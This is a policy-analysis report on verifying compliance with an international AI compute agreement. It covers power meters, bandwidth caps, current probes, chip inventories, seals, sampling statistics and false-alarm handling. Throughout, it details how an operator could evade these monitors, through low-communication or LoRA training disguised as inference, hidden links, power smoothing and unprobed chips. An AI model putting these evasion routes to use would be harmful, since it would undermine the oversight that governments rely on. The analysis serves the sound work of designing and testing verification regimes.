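Many experiments are small training runs, so a classifier on a single chip should often flag them. A meter on the whole building is less useful because each experiment has its own timing, and because Kimpson and colleagues set their alarm threshold to allow for a background of small training jobs. A bandwidth cap does not affect an experiment that fits inside one pod. The declared-work check would probably raise alarms constantly because researchers keep changing their code.

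The draft agreement requires approval only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The reference cluster could complete about 10,000 runs just below this threshold in the 93 days it would need for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

None of these small runs would produce a dangerous model, but they could show the operator how to train one with less computation. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could repeat a leading developer's results for a fraction of the original cost. Similarly, an operator could develop a better training method on the monitored cluster and use it for a smaller run elsewhere.

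A larger research effort can also end in a smaller final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Under a threshold based on the final run, GPT-5 would have counted as the smaller project.

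### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems such as programming tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes successful attempts more likely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this process as a large amount of inference with a small amount of traditional training.

The updates are not small in every sense. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while learning from it takes about 6, for a forward and a backward pass. If the developer uses every attempt for one update, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. But it takes up much more of the chips' time, because decode leaves their arithmetic units mostly idle. Suppose that generation runs at 5% of a chip's peak speed and updates at 35%. The ratio of the two times is then

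(2 / 0.05) : (6 / 0.35) = 40 : 17,

so generation takes 70% of the chip time. If the developer discards three out of four attempts because they teach the model little, generation takes about 90% of the time and also accounts for most of the operations.

The utilisation figures in this example are illustrative. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning as a whole, they give 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Their estimates of final training runs combine pre-training with reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from them how much of a frontier model's training compute goes to each.

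A power meter would register a mixture of serving and training. If all the chips alternate between generating attempts and updating the model, the training rhythm appears only during the updates, and a five-minute recording made between them may miss it. If separate chips do the two jobs, the rhythm continues but comes from only a minority of the chips (30% in the first example). Kimpson and colleagues did not test their tracker on a cluster where a minority of the chips train while the rest serve users.

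The effect of a bandwidth cap depends on where the operator generates attempts and where it updates the model. If both jobs fit inside one pod, the cap has no effect. If some pods generate attempts and another updates the model, the attempts travel as text. A busy 72-chip pod would send about 1.4 MB per second, the same as when it serves users. The updated weights that must be sent back are much larger. A full copy of the 671-billion-parameter model is as large as one set of its gradients, so sending it takes three hours at Lucid's cap and 124 days at Scher and Thiergart's.

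LoRA makes the copies much smaller. If the added parameters are 1% of the model, each copy is 13.4 GB, which takes less than two minutes to transfer at the higher cap and 30 hours at the lower cap. The lower cap would still slow this method considerably, unless the generating pods could work for a day or more with outdated weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether reinforcement learning can get around bandwidth limits and, if so, how much it would improve a model.

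A separate limit on outgoing traffic would also help here, but only on the pod that updates the model, because that pod has to send weights out. A pod that generates text receives weights and sends text, as a legitimate serving pod does.

### Fine-tuning and small runs inside one pod

Bandwidth caps do not slow a training run inside one pod. The draft agreement limits further training of an existing model to only 10^23 FLOP, and a single rack like Lucid's reference pod would reach that limit in four days to five weeks. Apart from working memory, LoRA needs little more memory than inference, so an operator could use it on models too large to train in full on the pod.

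Useful fine-tuning can be far smaller than the limit. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or less than half a per cent of the limit. One node with eight A100s could do this in about five days at 40% utilisation. The reference cluster has 12,500 such nodes.

A building's power meter could not isolate one node among so many. A probe on the node's own chips would probably detect full fine-tuning, but it might miss LoRA mixed with inference. If the verifier put probes on a randomly chosen tenth of the nodes, there would be only a 10% chance of covering that node.

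The danger of a small training run depends largely on the base model. Training on a billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pre-training, is unlikely to turn a weak model into a generally powerful one. But if a strong model is already on the cluster, a short run might remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests or improve it in one narrow field. Small runs are therefore a minor gap in a rule meant to prevent a new generation of more capable models, but a serious one in a rule meant to keep an existing model from helping someone build a biological weapon, because the expensive pre-training is already done.

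Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude such small runs. Their proposals cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so that governments can oversee frontier development without intruding on smaller projects.

### AI systems that do the research

An operator can also advance AI development without training anything on the monitored cluster, by running only inference. Agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out long tasks, can write training code, design experiments and analyse results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

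*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September estimate that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. The estimate is therefore a rough measure of who directed the research, and only weak evidence of how much faster the research went. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

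AI also plays a growing part in research judgements. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Workload signals cannot separate this research from ordinary customer use. Suppose one agent writes accounting software for a bank and another writes a training program for the operator. Both can use the same model on the same chips, which process a prompt, generate code one token at a time and send out a few kilobytes of text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that bandwidth limits cannot even distinguish inference on two different models. The declared-work check would flag neither agent, because running this model is the declared work.

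The difference is in the content of the requests and answers, which a low-access verifier may not read. Even a verifier who could read them would find some cases hard to judge, since customers also use agents to write machine-learning code.

A small part of a cluster could support a lot of this work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use an upper figure of 10,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1. At that rate, a 72-chip pod produces 720,000 tokens per second, enough to run 14,400 agents at once if each generates 50 tokens per second.

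The agents still need computing power to test their ideas. If the monitored cluster does no training, they must run their training experiments elsewhere, so limits on training can slow AI-run research even though no monitor can identify that research. Such limits do less to slow research that needs no training, such as finding ways to get better answers from an existing model by using more computation for each one. Barnett and Scher list the consequences of this approach, known as inference scaling, among the open questions in their agenda.

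### What a verifier could still restrict

One response is to adopt a narrower rule. A ban on pre-training above 10^26 FLOP is easier to verify than a ban on dangerous development, but it does not cover any of the activities above. Baker and colleagues treat this gap as a separate problem, because even if a verifier can confirm that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, someone still has to establish whether that limit addresses the danger.

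A ban on all training on a particular cluster would cover more, including reinforcement learning and most experiments, and could also be easier to check. Any optimiser update would be a violation, so the verifier would not need to estimate a run's size or distinguish permitted from prohibited fine-tuning. The verifier could check for violations with power probes and bandwidth caps. The ban's effectiveness would still depend on the detection rates for small, disguised runs, and it would not restrict AI-run research.

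Restricting which models an operator may load would reduce the danger from both fine-tuning and research agents, because what either can do depends on the underlying model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose loading models through a trusted server, which could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with a list of approved models and report to the verifier only whether there is a match. This requires slightly more than low access, since the weights have to pass through a device that both sides trust. Deciding which models to approve would probably require even more access, because someone has to test them.

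Checking a model when it is loaded also does not prevent later changes. The verifier could require regular reloads from the approved copy, which would delete any fine-tuning inside the pod, but the operator might send the changes out first. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a LoRA update with 1% as many parameters is 1.4 GB. The operator could send it out of the pod in 23 minutes at 1 MB per second, or in about three hours at 125 KB per second.

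A verifier with low access can limit total inference by limiting the cluster's energy use or the number of chips that are switched on, because neither requires knowing what the chips are doing. But the operator decides which work to cut. Suppose customers use 90% of a cluster's inference and research agents use 10%. If the limit halves total inference, the operator could drop all its customers and run five times as much research. An energy limit would also need regular revision, because newer chips and more efficient models produce more tokens with the same energy.

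Smaller pods are also compatible with low access, but pods of any size leave a gap. A pod with half the memory of Lucid's could serve and train models half as large. With either pod, the operator can train a model with about a seventh to a quarter as many parameters as the largest one it can serve, and can still use LoRA to fine-tune that largest model.

A verifier would need to look inside a developer's organisation to find out how much of its inference is spent on AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its R&D is done by AI and how it allocates its compute. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, with access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. A rival state would probably grant a verifier far less access.

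## Inspection practice: what has to be physically secured first

Even a verifier who never asks to see a developer's internal data has to know which chips are in the building, that the meters cover all the power those chips use, and that no link bypasses the bandwidth cap. The researchers who ran the experiments could take this for granted because they had set up the equipment themselves, but an inspector has to check it. If an operator keeps a few racks in an unmetered room, the power readings from the main hall will still look normal.

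*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses two terms from arms control for what a verifier has to show. Correctness means the known chips do what the operator declared. Completeness means the verifier has accounted for every chip that could train a model. Classifiers and bandwidth caps address only correctness.

In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on routine checks of individual facilities. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency now considers a broad range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities and adapts its inspections accordingly.

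### Counting the chips

As a simple first step, Scher and Thiergart propose that operators register their chips and where they keep them, and that inspectors visit to count the chips and check the identifiers of a random sample. They thought this could be ready in under a year. The identifiers are a weak point because someone can copy a printed serial number, and an electronic one is only as secure as the secret key stored in the chip. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect it from a state that physically possesses the chip.

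Sampling saves inspectors from opening every server. If a share *p* of the servers differs from the register, and every check finds the difference, then *n* random checks find at least one such server with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on AI treaties, gives a rule of thumb that follows from this formula. After *n* checks without a failure, an inspector can be 95% sure that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. For the reference cluster of 100,000 A100s in 12,500 servers, 300 clean checks would give an upper bound of about 1%, or 1,000 chips. That many chips could still reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 93 days. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks, covering almost a quarter of the servers.

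Inspectors have to search the building as well as sample chips from the register, because a sample cannot include a chip that the operator left off the register. The IAEA visits nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres. For a data centre that already exists, inspectors would have to compare the plans with the finished building, which is harder.

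The chip count is out of date as soon as someone moves a chip. To keep it accurate, Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming cameras at the chips and jointly monitoring the entrances. Data centres already have fences and cameras, which might be enough if both sides can monitor them. Inspectors can also attach seals, which show whether someone has opened a door or a box but don't prevent it. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

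Seals suit servers less well than nuclear material because servers need repairs. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs a technician's visit about once a year. At that rate, the reference cluster would need about 17 repairs a day, and any of them could be an innocent reason for a broken seal. Seals are more useful on things that nobody normally has to open, such as meter boxes, cable ducts and unused network ports. For the servers, the verifier would have to rely on cameras, a repair log and checks on the parts that technicians carry in and out.

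### What worked in arms control

The best-known precedent for monitored entrances comes from missile factories. American inspectors worked outside a missile plant in Russia for about two decades, first under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and then under START, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons. They could X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's factory without watching how it built its missiles.

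The method worked because missiles are large and have to leave through the gate. An AI chip fits in a rucksack, and two servers reach the draft agreement's registration limit of 16 H100s. Inspectors at a data centre would have to search much smaller items, both arriving and leaving. A forbidden training run also produces a file, which can leave through a network cable. Entrance monitoring can therefore help keep the chip count valid, but it cannot show what the chips produce.

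Cameras have a similar record of success and a similar limitation. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-evident containers to confirm that nuclear material stays in place when no inspector is present. In Iraq, a United Nations commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands to confirm that nobody ran prohibited tests. An engine test is easy to see, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model or serving one. In a data centre, cameras are therefore mainly useful for detecting whether anyone has added or removed chips or tampered with the meters or cables.

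Baker and colleagues class cameras and building checks as supplements because they consider such measures too narrow or too easy to circumvent on their own. But an operator who tries to defeat several measures at once needs more people, any of whom might talk.

### Meters that cover everything

A few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre's power use, but their readings include cooling and other equipment as well as the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest counting how many hours chips run by metering the unit that distributes power to each server.

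A meter on the grid connection does not measure electricity generated on site. Most data centres have backup generators, and some produce much of their own power. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Metering the cables that feed the racks, rather than each source of electricity, would cover both generators and batteries, as long as no other cable reaches the racks. Batteries can smooth out the fluctuations in power use that training causes, but they hardly affect a monthly energy total because they can only return what they have stored.

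The verifier can roughly check the power readings by measuring heat, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. If the cooling system removes much more heat than the metered power could produce, the verifier has missed a power source.

Both sides also have to trust the meter itself. Even if they vetted its design together, they need to know that the installed devices match that design. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator scan every device and take apart a random sample. The verifier could put the devices in tamper-evident housings and inspect a random sample of those.

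The operator could also insist that readings stay in the building. IAEA inspectors read their devices' logs on site while the facility's owner watches. Monthly visits would be too slow here, because the reference cluster could reach the draft agreement's limit in 22 hours. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a compromise in which sensors that detect hidden transmitters send the verifier only an alarm. A power monitor could do the same if the analysis ran inside the building.

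Inspection gives the least assurance about the chips inside the measuring devices. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted. Cankaya treats any processor that a party did not make domestically as untrusted, even after inspection, and proposes redundant devices from separate supply chains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids shared electronics by using optical splitters, passive glass parts that send the same signal to both sides' computers.

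Each party could likewise install its own power meter on the same cable, much as Lucid Computing suggests for traffic limiters, and compare the readings. On a university campus, Parshall found that two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, although their rated accuracy was 0.5%. If one party altered its readings by even 1%, the difference should be obvious.

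The comparison would not show which meter was wrong, or whether anyone had cheated. Cankaya warns that cheating becomes much less risky if the operator can blame every mismatch on a fault, and that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. The parties would need to test the devices beforehand to learn how they normally fail, and agree on the steps for investigating a mismatch and deciding whether it came from error or malice.

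### Links that bypass the cap

Traffic on a storage or management network would bypass a bandwidth cap, so inspectors have to trace every cable that leaves a pod before they can rely on the cap. They also have to look inside servers for undeclared network cards and wireless parts.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how thorough such inspections would have to be and describes several levels. Inspectors could check most of a data centre's pods visually and with measuring instruments. Opening a server takes it out of service temporarily but exposes undeclared devices. X-rays can show where a component differs from a known good example. Taking a component apart destroys it, and the study leaves open whether even this would reliably expose parts that a state had hidden during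 manufacture.

After the first inspection, the verifier needs to know that nobody has changed the cabling. Scher and Thiergart rely on cameras and random visits, and they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. Cankaya would continuously monitor the cables of the verifier's devices, the people who enter, and the radio and sound signals that servers emit. The verifier would check seals only occasionally, because Cankaya does not expect any seal to be reliable by itself against a highly capable state.

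MIRI's example design combines metal enclosures around groups of eight racks with jammers, sensors, guards, unannounced inspections and filters on the power cables. Based on three weeks of research, the study estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's cost. The estimate leaves out guards and inspectors.

The design aims to limit hidden traffic to a few kilobits per second, which is slow enough to make most forms of distributed training impractical. At 5 kilobits per second, sending one set of gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model would take 68 years, and sending the 9 GB update from the earlier example of compressed, low-communication training would take 167 days. A 1.4 GB LoRA update for a 70-billion-parameter model would take only 26 days, and the same link could carry about 300 tokens of text per second. A hidden link this slow could therefore support secret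 use of a model, but hardly any pre-training across pods.

MIRI chose this target to protect network taps, which have to capture nearly all communication. Bandwidth caps still work with more leakage. Even under the strictest proposed cap, 1 megabit per second, a hidden link of 100 kilobits per second would add only 10% to what the pod is allowed to send. A verifier who relies on caps could probably use simpler shielding than MIRI describes.

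### Chips outside the declared cluster

Inspections of a declared cluster cannot rule out a second, secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as an agreement's compute threshold falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first part to fail, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. They report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the chips to the companies that own them.

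Parshall's grid study examines whether electricity records could help find the rest. A group of 16 H100s with cooling draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly 20 times as much as an average American household. Such a site would stand out if it had its own meter. Only six of the 796 buildings in one dataset had both a high average load and an almost constant one. Utilities already find hidden loads of this kind. The power company in British Columbia compared readings along its lines to locate illegal cannabis farms and reduced electricity theft by more than 80%.

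A site hidden behind the meter of a large business would not stand out, so Parshall calculated how many random inspections it would take to find one. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips within a fifth of their load. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 of these sites to finish within two years. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The US workplace safety agency carries out roughly 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 sites, so finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. By the same calculation, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs two sites, and finding one would take about 91,000.

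These figures are based on the assumptions that every visit to the right site finds the chips and that hosts keep the hidden load to a fifth of their own load. They also depend on trustworthy meter data, which a government has at home but not in a rival country. Parshall leaves out power produced off the grid.

Energy accounting can also help check whether a site's declaration is complete. The power that enters should equal the sum of the readings inside, apart from losses, so an unexplained remainder could indicate a hidden room. At a 150-megawatt site like Meta's, an error of 0.5% leaves 750 kilowatts unexplained, enough to run and cool about 460 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about two months but would need 17 years for 10^26 FLOP. If all the meters agreed as closely as the pair on the university campus, the remainder would shrink to 30 kilowatts, enough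 for little more than one group of 16 chips. Parshall proposes combining grid and on-site measurements but has not yet tested this.

### How low the access really is

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access from methods that need the inspected state's approval. Most of the checks above need that approval, and several need inspectors in the hall.

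| Where the verifier works | What the verifier can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the site, without consent | Whether a large facility exists and gives off heat | Chips, exact power use, links |
| At the gate and the supply cable | Deliveries, people, power from the grid | Generators, chips already inside, links between pods |
| In the hall | Number of racks, coverage of the meters, visible cables | Parts inside the servers |
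| Inside the servers | Identity of the chips, undeclared devices | Parts hidden during manufacture |

"Low access" accurately describes what inspectors learn about code, data and model weights, which they never see, but it understates their access to the building. An inspector who walks through the hall learns how many chips the operator has and how they are connected, and could in principle plant a device. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected side reduce this risk by accompanying inspectors at all times. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive facilities rely more on technical monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access, although somebody would still have to install the monitors and confirm that they cover everything.

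Inspectors could do much of the intrusive work before the cluster starts operating, when it holds no secrets. They could check the building, open the servers, trace the cables and install the meters. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes remote checks as less robust than visits but useful as a cheaper follow-up. Repairs and new hardware would still require some later visits.

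Inspection is harder when the verifier wants more assurance. Ordinary visits are possible now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware. The framework's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

A verifier who must stay outside the building cannot count chips or enforce a cap between pods. The verifier could meter the supply cable and look for the pattern of power use typical of training, but could not rule out generators or smoothing equipment inside. Outside monitoring is best suited to confirming that a large facility is switched off, because thousands of working chips need a lot of power and give off heat whatever the power source.

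## Combining the signals: a minimum package for one cluster

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four tasks: confirming that the declared work ran, that it followed the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that no unknown clusters exist. They judge a verification scheme's reliability by the task it handles worst, because an operator who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check.

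Each of the six layers contains a method for every task, so each could in principle work alone. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters, backed by re-running some of the declared work on a trusted cluster. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

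A low-access verifier can still use the sensors but not the methods that examine the workload itself, so it cannot confirm that the declared work ran. The three human layers remain almost fully usable, because an employee can report a hidden training run without handing over any code. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier secures, so that nobody can tell who reported something. Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model, but a state might limit a secret run to a few loyal staff, and automation could reduce the number of people who need to know about it.

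Baker and colleagues count workload classification only as a supplement, but they point out that a narrower rule needs less verification. A verifier who only wants to confirm that a cluster did no large-scale development doesn't have to check what its inference was for. Classifying the workloads, or locking chips into groups too small for training, could be enough. A low-access package can aim to support this narrower claim.

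### A candidate package

The package below combines parts of several proposals, and nobody has tested them together. It is for the reference cluster of 100,000 A100s and assumes the operator has declared the cluster inference-only. Any training on the cluster, whatever its size, is therefore a violation. Permitted training would move to other chips under closer supervision.

The operator regroups the 12,500 servers into about 1,560 pods of 64 chips. At 40% utilisation, one pod would need 145 days to reach 10^23 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. A hardware limiter caps each pod's traffic at 1 MB per second in each direction.

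| Part | What it adds | What the verifier learns | Cost | What the verifier loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed inventory | Confirms which chips, power cables and network links exist | Number and layout of the chips | Inspectors in the hall, who open about 300 servers | Any assurance that the other readings cover the whole cluster |
| Facility meter | Measures total energy and detects chips working in step | How busy the site is over time | A few meters and fast recorders | A cheap check for hidden links between pods |
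| Capped pods | Make ordinary training across pods impractical | Volume of traffic | Perhaps $16 million, plus changes to serving software | The main obstacle to one large run |
| Current probes on 300 chips | Detect training inside a pod | Current patterns, which might reveal secrets | Probes, recorders and witnessed reference recordings | The ability to detect training that communicates rarely |
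| Positive controls | Show that the monitors still work | Little that is new | Some chip time and the operator's cooperation | Any reason to trust a monitor that stays quiet |

The cap works only if the pods send bare text. Cankaya notes that a common format for streaming answers adds about 250 bytes of packaging to every token. DeepSeek has reported about 14,800 output tokens per second from a server with eight newer chips. At that rate, a 64-chip pod would send about 0.24 MB per second at two bytes per token, but 30 MB per second with the packaging. Equipment outside the pod would have to add the packaging. Sending images would require a higher cap.

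The $16 million is a rough upper estimate. Cankaya puts hardware that can read and fingerprint traffic at less than $10,000 a unit, and a limiter does a simpler task. For comparison, H100s with the same total speed as the reference cluster would have cost about $1 billion in 2025. The probes are harder to price because the experiments used laboratory instruments.

The verifier needs to test each monitor separately with a deliberate violation. If the probes flag all 60 test runs of disguised training, the verifier can be 95% confident that they miss less than 5% of such training. To test the limiters, the verifier tries to send data faster than the cap allows.

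The facility meter is harder to test because the cap prevents the synchronised training that the meter is meant to detect. The verifier could instead run a program that has a similar rhythm but trains nothing, since such programs also set off Kimpson and colleagues' detector. The program would have to run on many chips at once, using the chips' clocks to keep them in step.

### Why power and network signals complement each other

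A bandwidth cap fails if the operator finds another path for the data or sends much less of it. A facility meter fails if the chips stop working in step or if something smooths their power draw. These weaknesses have different causes, so an operator who evades one check can still be caught by another.

| What the operator does | Facility meter | Bandwidth cap | Probes on the chips involved |
|---|---|---|---|
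| Trains one model across pods in the ordinary way | Shows a rhythm | Stretches each step to many hours | Detect it |
| Does the same over a hidden cable | Shows a rhythm | No effect | Detect it |
| Uses a hidden cable and smooths the power | May miss it | No effect | Depends on the smoothing method |
| Trains copies in separate pods that rarely exchange updates | May miss it, because the pods are out of step | Little effect if the updates are small | Detect it |
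| Mixes LoRA with inference inside one pod | Cannot isolate it | No effect | May miss it |
| Uses AI agents for research | Cannot tell it from serving | No effect | Cannot tell it from serving |

Once the cap is in place, the meter is mainly useful for checking that the cap works. The pods should then be unable to train in step, so meter readings that rise and fall together suggest either a hidden link between pods or a harmless program that happens to repeat.

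Low-communication training is the main reason for adding probes. With 150-fold compression, an update for a 70-billion-parameter model is about 0.93 GB and takes 16 minutes to send under the cap. If the pods exchange updates every 100 ten-second steps, or about every 17 minutes, the cap hardly slows them. Averaging 1,560 copies of the model would waste much of the computation. But even if only 15% of the computation were useful, the lowest share in Rahman's simulation of scattered training, the whole cluster would achieve the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

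### How many chips to probe

The sampling formula for server checks also applies to probes. If a share *s* of the chips is training, the verifier needs about 3/*s* randomly placed probes for a 95% chance of covering at least one of those chips. If a probe recognises training only some of the time, the verifier multiplies *s* by the probe's detection rate. The table's last column uses a detection rate of 48%, the low end of the range that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for LoRA mixed with inference when their classifier had seen other disguises.

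| Share of chips training | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Probes needed at 100% detection | Probes needed at 48% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days | 29 | 61 |
| 1% | 93 days | 299 | 623 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 years | 2,995 | 6,240 |

About 300 probes are therefore enough to cover a run that would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, if they reliably recognise training. The last column is optimistic because it assumes that misses vary from chip to chip. A disguise that works on one chip will probably work on similar chips, in which case more probes won't help much.

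The verifier should place the probes in different pods, because the chips in a pod often do the same work. The operator also mustn't know which chips have working probes, or they could put the hidden run on the other 99,700. One solution is to attach identical sealed boxes to all 12,500 servers and put recorders in only some of them, though this adds to the cost.

Moving the probes helps detect smaller runs. If only 100 chips are training, 300 probes have a 26% chance of covering at least one of them. If the verifier draws a new random sample every week, the chance reaches 98% after 13 weeks, by which time the 100 chips would have performed about 10^23 FLOP. This calculation multiplies the weekly chances of missing all 100 chips, which is valid because the draws are independent, but it would be wrong if the operator could learn of the next draw and move the work.

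### Why more monitors mean more false alarms

The facility test has a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If the verifier restarts it every day, one meter will raise a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. Running the same test on 1,000 rack meters would produce about one false alarm a day. If the meters' errors were independent, only 37% of days would pass without one.

To get back to one false alarm every 1,000 days across all the meters, each meter's daily false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million. The test's alarm threshold would have to rise from 1,000 to 1,000,000. A run that would have set off the alarm after five strongly suspicious windows would now set it off after nine, which takes 45 minutes instead of 25. The added delay is small for an obvious run but could be much longer for a faint one.

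False alarms are a bigger problem for the probes. Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 300 probes would produce 34 an hour, far too many to investigate.

The share of time that each chip spends in alarm is a better measure. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost continuously during undeclared work, but for no more than about 0.1% of idle time (the upper end of the 95% interval). To reach 10^24 FLOP in 93 days, an operator must use about 1% of the cluster's chip time for training, whether on a few chips all day or on all the chips for a few minutes a day. The average share of time in alarm across the probes should then rise to around 1%.

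That tenfold difference comes from only one chip and one small model. The verifier would have to measure the honest rate on the real cluster, and a routine software update could raise that rate on thousands of chips at once.

### Why detection rates do not multiply

In one of the disguises that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the facility test missed 73% of five-minute windows, and 13% of the runs lasted the whole day without setting off an alarm. If the windows had been independent, the chance of missing all 288 in a day would have been 0.73^288, or less than one in 10^39.

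Part of the difference arises because an alarm requires more than one flagged window. The windows were also far from independent. A run that escaped detection in the morning was likely to escape it in the afternoon, because each run kept the same basic rhythm all day and that rhythm largely determined how well the disguise worked. Runs with a basic rhythm between about 0.9 and 1.3 cycles per second were flagged in only 1 to 7% of windows.

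Different sensors can also fail together. Suppose a meter misses 13% of runs, a probe system 5% and a traffic alarm 10%. If the misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.065% of runs. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the operator has found one method that defeats all three. The chance of missing a run is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00065 ≈ 5.1%

The shared weakness accounts for almost all of the risk, and adding another sensor with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

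The candidate package has several weaknesses that could each defeat more than one safeguard. The facility meter and the probes both measure current, so extra computation that smooths a chip's power draw could affect both. One hidden network could bypass every limiter. An unregistered room with its own generator would escape all the monitors, and a corrupt inspection team could compromise the seals, meters and probes.

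If a verifier does not know how the sensors' failures are related, it can count only on the detection rate of the best single sensor for each kind of violation. It should also plan for a false alarm rate equal to the sum of the sensors' individual rates, because the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm can be that high.

### What happens after an alarm

The response should depend on how much of the cluster could be involved. If an alarm comes from one pod, inspectors have time to ask questions, since the pod would need months to reach even 10^23 FLOP. A training rhythm detected at the facility meter is more urgent, because the whole cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in 22 hours. Inspectors would need to be on site or have the right to request a pause within hours.

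The verifier should respond to most alarms by first asking the operator for an explanation. The operator could answer with a repair log or the time of a software update. It could also repeat the work with harmless prompts while the verifier watches the current. If the pattern that triggered the alarm reappears, the reference recordings may have been incomplete. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to handle such questions. Similar commissions have helped resolve ambiguities in arms control.

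The repeat doesn't prove what program was running. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check a declaration without showing it to the verifier. One of the operator's employees reads the relevant part on a supervised computer. Representatives of both sides are present but cannot see the screen, and the employee tells the verifier whether the declaration matches the actual work. This protects the code but depends on the employee's honesty.

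If doubts remain, the verifier can move more probes to the pod, then inspect its cables and open its servers. The operator could also agree to erase the pod and reload an approved model, which would destroy any hidden training progress not saved elsewhere but do little harm to an honest operator. Pausing the pod during the inspection would idle only 0.06% of the cluster's chips.

Inspecting the code comes last and should be temporary. An automated test could give the verifier a yes or no, and more detail only if the result is unclear. Pausing the whole cluster would stop a suspected violation there, but at a high economic cost.

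Frequent false alarms may teach the verifier to dismiss anomalies, according to a reader's comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*. A cheating operator could then set off alarms and expect them to be dismissed too. To guard against this, the parties can agree in advance on how many false alarms to expect. If honest work causes one a week on average, a 13-week period should bring about 13. If the alarms are independent, more than 20 would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time, so exceeding 20 could automatically trigger an inspection. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter an operator from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one.

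### More access: fingerprints of all traffic

The next step could be to record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes doing this with hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint calculated from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, while the operator stores the original data. Later, the verifier chooses a random sample of hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a closed facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

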